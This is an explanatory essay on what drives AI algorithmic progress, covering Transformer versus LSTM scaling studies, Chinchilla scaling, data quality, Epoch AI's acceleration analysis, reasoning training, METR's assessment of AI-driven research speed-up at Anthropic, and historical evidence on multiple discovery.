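Combining the changes had less effect than these figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them together, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. Each design's components were chosen to work together, so swapping only one probably does extra damage. The full move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this small scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

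The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each budget:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated level that no model can get below, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

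The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. When the two losses are set equal, the compute a Transformer needs to match an LSTM grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget. Extending the fitted curves to the budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

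A Transformer built with the older components had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The improvements since 2017 shifted the curve a little but didn't make it much steeper.

The other scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identified is a change in how developers split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data, not a new model design. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that most extra compute should go into size. For a hundredfold increase in compute, their formula recommends a model about 29 times as big and only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each in this example. This rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind built to demonstrate it. Later work attributed the earlier error partly to the small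 size of the 2020 models.

The correction makes little difference in small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, which they estimate was the typical training compute for notable models in 2023. They assumed that developers followed the 2020 rule and then switched to the 2022 one, which nobody can confirm for many models.

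At that 2023 budget, multiplying their estimates gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. We can again use logarithms to assign each innovation a share of that gain.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Switch to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
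| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88 percent. The total falls short of the older 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations, or errors in their own curves could explain the gap.

### One great idea, or a lot of compute?

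These results support the view that a few decisive ideas drive progress. One invention produced 72 percent of the measured gain in methods, and nearly all the changes researchers made to the Transformer over the next six years added very little by comparison. A developer whose compute grew fivefold a year would need more than three and a half years to close a 352-fold gap. It would probably have taken longer with LSTMs, because their step-by-step training makes it hard to use many chips at once.

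The same findings also support the opposite view, that compute drives progress. At 10^16 operations, the same innovations might have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of better hardware. Most of the Transformer's eventual gains came from running it on far more chips. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of an earlier version of its own paper, suggests that compute scaling may be behind what looks like algorithmic progress.

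A hypothetical example shows why both views can fit the same facts. Suppose a field starts with LSTMs and switches to the Transformer while its compute grows 100,000-fold. Compared with LSTMs, the Transformer makes compute 10 times as effective at the original scale and 1,000 times as effective at the new one. Matching the field's final models with LSTMs would then take 100,000 × 1,000, or 10^8, times as much compute as the field had at the start.

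If the idea comes first in the calculation, it adds one power of ten and the growth in compute adds the other seven, so the idea gets 12.5 percent of the credit. If compute comes first, it adds five powers of ten to the old LSTMs and switching to the Transformer adds three, so the idea gets 37.5 percent. The results differ because two of the eight powers of ten required both the idea and the compute, and whichever comes second in the calculation gets the credit for them.

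The Shapley method, which averages over both orders, would give the idea 25 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it to study image recognition and found that better algorithms mattered about as much as growing compute. The shares always add up to 100 percent because the method splits the joint gain equally, but no experiment could show that an equal split is correct.

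It makes more sense to ask what would have happened without one of them. In the example, the field would have been three powers of ten behind without the Transformer and seven behind without the growth in compute. These losses add up to ten, more than the total gain of eight, because both include the gain that required the two together. An idea can therefore be indispensable even if compute gets most of the credit. But if somebody else would soon have invented the Transformer, the field would not have gone without it for long.

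*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this kind of comparison using numbers from an earlier version of the MIT paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, about half as much on a logarithmic scale, and almost all of that improvement would still have come from the Transformer.

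### Which innovations need compute?

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, distinguish compute-independent innovations, which give similar gains at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt at low compute but bring larger gains at high compute. To test the distinction, they trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps with and without a given innovation, then compared how many steps each run took to reach the same loss.

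Layer normalization, one of the compute-independent examples, rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a steady range. It gave a gain of 1.84-fold in the smaller model and 1.42-fold in the larger. Multi-query attention, one of the compute-dependent examples, makes a Transformer's parallel attention calculations share one stored summary of the earlier tokens, where each would normally have its own. This saves a lot of memory when a model is writing long answers, though it can reduce quality somewhat. Its measured gain in training was 0.67 in the smaller model, meaning it wasted about a third of the compute, and 0.93 in the larger.

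The results are suggestive at best. The two models differ only about twofold in size, and layer normalization's gain shrank noticeably between them, although a compute-independent gain should stay about the same. The figures for multi-query attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, it finished with a slightly lower loss than the baseline (3.535 against 3.542), so its gain should have been at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition. Correcting that would strengthen their case, because the innovation would then go from harmful in the smaller model to mildly helpful in the larger one.

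A third technique, mixture-of-experts, uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, and how it is classified can matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant twofold gain, based on others' research. Sanderson and colleagues classed it as compute-dependent, and Forethought cites two later studies that agree, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Reclassifying just the twofold gain as scale-dependent would raise the share of scale-dependent innovations in the MIT total from 88 to about 97 percent.

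Compute also affects which ideas researchers discover. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of large runs. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments may therefore discard its best ideas and keep some bad ones.

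### How far can small experiments be trusted?

The MIT team did its final training runs in three days on eight graphics chips that were several years old. It drew its conclusions about 2023 by extending the fitted curves far beyond those runs. Anson Ho, whose 22,000-fold estimate the team set out to explain, wrote for Epoch AI that this meant "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The strength of scale dependence might change somewhere in that range.

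Small errors in α make a large difference when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two values of α by 25 percent in either direction. With the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, where they had real measurements, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The central estimate for the same period has also changed, from 6,930-fold in the conference abstract to 3,360-fold later. In all the team's tests, though, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the total. The conclusion that a couple of scale-dependent changes dominated is therefore much safer than any particular number.

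The curves fit the measurements closely, so the main risk is that the team set up the models poorly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that adding a second layer made their LSTM worse. But a better setup might still make LSTMs improve faster with compute, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage at large scales. Researchers similarly believed for a long time that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than its rivals for training Transformers, until others found settings that removed most of the gap.

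Even with perfect measurements, the estimated rate of progress would also depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts and change nothing else. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they remain twice as efficient, so the annual improvement is zero. Measuring against an old design can therefore show rapid progress even when there are no new inventions.

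Byrnes thinks this accounts for most of the threefold yearly gain that Ho and others estimated. He considers the Transformer, used with sensible settings, a major idea, and thinks later improvements to the core learning method have added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He describes himself as far from an expert, and his tenfold figure is partly a guess. The estimate he criticises was also partly protected against the problem, because its data included Transformers of many sizes from the same years. That variation helps separate the effect of a later date from the effect of more compute, but only weakly, because later models were usually bigger too.

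Byrnes leaves several things out of that tenfold limit, including reasoning training, better data, and methods that let models handle long texts. He considers the long-text methods important but cannot quantify them. The MIT study covers innovations only up to 2023 and excludes reasoning models.

### Is it really the data?

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a model released in late 2024 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the designs are. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a Transformer like GPT-2, with mixture-of-experts and some changes to attention. He thinks scale-dependent innovations and better training data each explain part of the puzzle.

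In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He writes that the two have almost the same architecture and training method, but Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3's developers trained it on much more text, including large amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tasks in benchmarks. Millidge also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell expert-written training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from the big AI developers.

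Spending on data shows that developers value it, but not how much capability they got for the money. Qwen3 also had more data and compute than Llama 2, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of better data. And if developers chose the data to resemble the tests, some of the improvement may be specific to those tests. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change makes the bigger difference.

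In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

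This is compatible with the MIT result because the two experiments start from different places. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2's, which already uses the Transformer, so their experiment starts after the largest gain in the MIT study. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so they could not have detected an improvement in data. They took a figure for that gain, at most threefold, from other research and left it out of their main total. Together, the experiments suggest that the Transformer mattered most, and that in the years after it, data improved efficiency more than design did.

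The 12-fold figure also needs some caution because it overlaps with the 3.7-fold gain, much as the separate components did in the MIT ablations. When Patel and Han changed both data and recipe, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two figures would give 44-fold. Other benchmarks, such as coding tests, might also have given quite different numbers.

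Patel and Han think work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They note that a comparison of small runs cannot show this benefit. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the advantage of filtering shrinks as compute budgets grow, unlike the Transformer's, which increases.

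Filtering is only one way to improve data, and neither experiment tested text written by experts or by other models. Ho thinks better data explains recent progress more easily than scale-dependent methods do, because capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute. But some of that data took compute to produce. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, analysts usually count only the smaller model's training run, so the compute that went into the large model shows up in their estimates as an improvement in efficiency.

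## Why has progress sped up since 2024?

AI capability has improved faster since 2024. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If compute produced most of the gains, capability should have climbed at a fairly steady pace too.

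Neither result means that compute stopped mattering. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

rate of progress = k × (ln a + ln b)

As before, a and b are the yearly growth factors of training compute and efficiency, and k converts effective compute into index points. If a stays at 5, compute adds the same number of points every year, and a developer that stopped adding chips would miss those gains. But if the rate of progress doubles while a stays the same, either b has risen or k has, meaning the same effective compute now yields more points. Compute could therefore account for much of the level models have reached, while something else caused the acceleration.

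### How Epoch AI found the break

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the ECI. It then fitted a line with one bend in it:

ECI(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is β₁ before the bend at date τ, where the last term is zero, and β₁ + β₂ after it. A computer tried 5,000 possible dates, found the best line for each, and kept the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

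A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise extra parameters and for which lower is better. The bent line scored moderately lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line scored lower on AIC in 90 percent of the samples and on BIC in about 80 percent.

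The speed-up is more certain than its size or date. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. The analysis didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden bend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual coding tasks. To avoid favoring curves that only fit past data well, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

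On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on any single measure, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain. On WeirdML V2, one straight line through all the models worked best, so Epoch AI saw no acceleration there.

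### The break comes before the first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The bend in the ECI comes five months earlier, and even its 90 percent interval ends on 19 August, before that release. Taken at face value, this would rule out reasoning models as the cause.

The method explains at least some of the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two parts of its line to meet at the bend, so the line could not jump. If reasoning models started at a higher level, the data contain a jump, and the line has to steepen early to reach it.

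Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the two kinds of model. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. This method would therefore produce a bend in roughly the spring of 2024 even if reasoning models had caused the whole acceleration.

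The dates may also contain an error. The original data give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. Epoch AI's later data give the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. If the first analysis paired the September score with the May date, it showed the frontier rising too early. METR's time horizons, which come from different tests, start growing about 40 percent faster in October 2024, just after o1-preview's release.

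Still, progress may have picked up before reasoning models arrived. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the top score in Epoch AI's later data rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, the top score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. The average of 6 points a year combines a year of almost no progress with one nearly as fast as the reasoning era. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the flat year may partly reflect measurement error. If the flat year was real, something other than reasoning training, perhaps better data, was already speeding up progress.

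### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

Pre-training teaches a language model to imitate text, including text by people who got the answer wrong or didn't show their work. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for solving problems whose answers can be checked. Developers use different methods, but the basic procedure is simple.

The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. Some attempts may include thousands of tokens of working before the answer. The program then scores each attempt, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

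The next step is to compare each attempt with the others on the same problem:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the mark for attempt i and r̄ is the average mark. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. It repeats this over a great many problems.

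If a model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries a second approach, training makes it do these things more often, without anyone having to show it how to reason. Its attempts also tend to get longer during training, so a reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers a question.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because every score then equals the average and every Aᵢ is zero. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 82 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that solves it one time in 10,000 has a chance of only about 0.16 percent. The method therefore needs a starting model that is already fairly good, and until then such models had mostly come from large amounts of pre-training. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and weak starting models may be one reason it did so little for language models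 before 2024.

### A new method, or more compute in a new place?

DeepSeek's models provide an unusually clean test of what the method adds. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by further training DeepSeek-V3, which was less than a month old. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train and R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, an increase of 18 percent. V3 has an ECI score of 133.1, and R1 has a score of 139.7.

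An 18 percent increase is about a tenth of a year's growth in compute at the usual rate of fivefold a year. Even if compute had produced all 6 of the ECI points that non-reasoning models gained each year, this increase would have added only about 0.6 points. The actual gain was 6.6 points, about 11 times as much. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute that R1 uses when answering, and the gain looks smaller on METR's tasks, where the time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27 with heavily overlapping margins of error. But the added training compute can explain the ECI gain only if compute spent on reinforcement learning is far more productive than compute spent on pre-training, and that difference in productivity is what the new method contributed.

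A one-off improvement of this kind explains why reasoning models started higher, but not why they kept improving faster. The most popular explanation for the faster improvement is that developers scaled up the compute used for post-training, which started as such a small part of the budget that they could multiply it at little extra cost.

A developer that uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only about doubling its total compute. Another tenfold increase would take the total from 200 units to 1,100, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

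*METR Time Horizons*, an essay prompted by METR's January 2026 update, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending.

Some developers may have reached that point early. Epoch AI assumed that xAI used between 10% and 100% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Yet the ECI shows no slowdown since then. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to reasoning models' record scores up to June 2026 gives 165.3 for the start of September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Either most developers could still expand reinforcement learning cheaply, or other improvements replaced it. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2027, but the low starting point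 seems increasingly unlikely to be the full explanation.

The acceleration may also partly reflect what the tests measure. Three of Epoch AI's four measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best in these areas, and developers have concentrated on them. WeirdML V2, the exception, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Even so, the evidence best supports the claim that the rate of progress roughly doubled on checkable tasks. How much it rose on other work is unknown.

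Epoch AI warns against attributing the speedup to reinforcement learning alone, because several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models started writing out long chains of reasoning, and developers let them use more compute on each answer. No public experiment separates the effects of these changes at the scale of frontier models.

The speedup since 2024 only partly supports the claim that compute produces most of the gains. Training compute did not grow faster after 2024, so its growth alone does not explain the speedup. A better explanation is that researchers found a new way to use compute, reasoning training, and capability then rose quickly as developers moved compute into it. Reasoning training seems to resemble the Transformer in that its value depends on how much compute developers use for it.

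### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Training methods seem to explain the more recent speed-up at Anthropic less well. Researchers spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining the company from inside for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether its models were improving faster, how much of any speed-up came from using AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

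According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information Anthropic showed METR included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of how efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning had become, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

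The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is consistent with METR's broader estimate of a doubling from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

That baseline begins around the time of the bend in Epoch AI's data. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore in addition to the one that accompanied reasoning models, and a low starting rate in 2023 cannot explain much of it. But METR acknowledges, as Infobae reports, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

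The most important finding for the compute-first view is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. METR had the company's actual compute figures, which outside analysts have to guess.

As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's compute grew fivefold a year throughout and its efficiency grew threefold a year at first. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast with no change in compute growth, efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold a year. Compute's share of the growth would then fall from 59 percent to 31 percent, even though compute contributed as much as before. The 34-fold figure assumes that index points track effective compute in a fixed way, so it shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Compute's share would still fall if the true figure were somewhat different.

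### Is it only Anthropic?

The result depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at its old rate. The evidence that the rate itself increased comes from the unreleased models.

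On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, which is close to METR's figure, although this partial check depends on only three models.

The acceleration is much smaller when other companies' models are included. The best score from any developer rose about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and about 18 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Epoch AI fits a single straight line through the whole period since September 2024.

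Catching up explains part of the difference. In October 2025, Anthropic's best model was more than 3 points behind OpenAI's, and by June 2026 it was slightly ahead. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its competitors already use, without anyone finding a way to do research faster. The unreleased models may mean that the frontier as a whole is now accelerating too, but the public data up to September 2026 don't show a doubling.

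### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speedup in Anthropic's model improvement since October 2025 to AI. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and everything else contributed 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

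That fits an estimate Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in a podcast interview in February 2026. He said coding models made the company's work perhaps 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. Most of the effect that METR describes must therefore have appeared after February.

Several of Anthropic's internal measures rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody has audited these numbers. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code as in earlier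 years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Staff give even higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, employees using the newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

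According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely for Mythos.

Large gains on some tasks can still produce only a modest gain for the company. Imagine that AI makes 55 percent of research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 percent unchanged. The work then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so research goes only about twice as fast. The unchanged part probably includes waiting for experiments to finish. Experiments need chips, and so do the AI agents that help design and run them, so a company would get a smaller speed-up from AI assistance if its compute stopped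 growing.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower figures before METR finished. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September 2026, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own 1.9 to newer, unreleased models. All three figures are based on Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also do not show that the pace is still increasing, because 1.5 was a minimum and both it and 1.7 lie within METR's interval.

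Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is consistent with METR's estimate. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's twofold figure instead compares the present pace of progress with the past pace. On METR's central numbers, AI makes progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is also less than double.

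Anthropic and METR disagree about how much AI development had accelerated by the summer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

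Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The redactions matter most for the 80 percent figure. Anyone can compare the slopes of two lines, but dividing the difference between AI and other causes requires judging evidence that the public cannot see. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements too.

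### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If better tools make research twice as fast and then stop improving, progress continues at the new rate without speeding up further. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner, even though researchers usually find the easier improvements first.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explain a new economic model of AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July 2026. They ask whether AI's contribution to AI research could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating on its own.

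Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research s times as fast because it improves the AI doing some of that research. If each doubling also needs d times as much research as the one before, it takes d/s times as long.

If s is 1.5 and d is 1.25, the doublings take 12 months, 10 months, 8.3 months and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than 72 months in total, though in reality some limit would stop this long before then. If s is 1.25 and d is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 14.4 months and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research at every step.

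METR's measurement does not show which case applies. In both, s is greater than 1, so a company would see a large initial speed-up. Researchers would also have to know how fast new improvements are getting harder to find and whether some part of the work, such as compute, could limit the speed-up. If AI systems can propose a thousand experiments a day but the company has enough chips to run only fifty, better AI will raise s mainly by choosing better experiments to run.

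METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a serious bottleneck over the following twelve months. It said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and that it was not confident in the latest one. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains so far came mainly from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were likely to matter more soon. As long as people have to choose the experiments and judge the results, their time also limits progress.

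## Would a missed breakthrough have been found by someone else?

The Transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in model design since 2012. Nobody can test how soon another team would have found it, or a design about as good, if its inventors had worked on something else in 2017. But sociologists and economists have studied the same question in other sciences for about a century.

### Multiple discovery

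In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen. The list suggests that a discovery becomes very likely once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, whoever is working at the time.

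The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery made by only one person needs explaining, and often the reason is that others heard about it before they could make it themselves. The scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

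Merton thought that genius was real. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that each of a great scientist's discoveries would eventually have been made by someone else, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them all.

The list contains only ideas that at least two people found, leaving out those that one person found or that nobody has found yet, so it cannot show how common multiple discovery is. Single discoveries prove little against the theory either, because nobody has a reason to invent something that is already well known. Merton himself noted that we rarely know how many other people worked on a problem and failed.

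Some of the repeat discoveries also came long after the first. The list includes Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which three botanists rediscovered in 1900. That fits the theory that somebody else would have found it eventually, but a 35-year delay would be enormous in AI.

### The odds of a second discoverer

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count all the ideas in a field, including those with only one discoverer. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project would be about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, teams submit their protein models to a central database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein, which happened for 2.9 percent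 of proteins. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of US patent applications.

These rates give a rough idea of what happens when someone abandons an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is p each year, the probability that nobody has done so after T years is

P = (1 − p)^T

If p is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. If p is 10 percent, the chance is 12 percent.

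Clancy thinks the higher rate may be closer to the truth for important ideas, because more people look for them. Papers on proteins that two teams had worked on received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. But researchers have to recognise in advance that an idea is promising, so the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

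How much losing one team delays a breakthrough depends heavily on how many others are working on the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team has a 10 percent chance of solving it in a given year. Ten teams would have an even chance of at least one success within eight months, and removing one team would add less than a month. Two teams would need 3.3 years to reach an even chance, and removing one would double that time. A race that draws more companies into the same problem could therefore make each inventor easier to replace.

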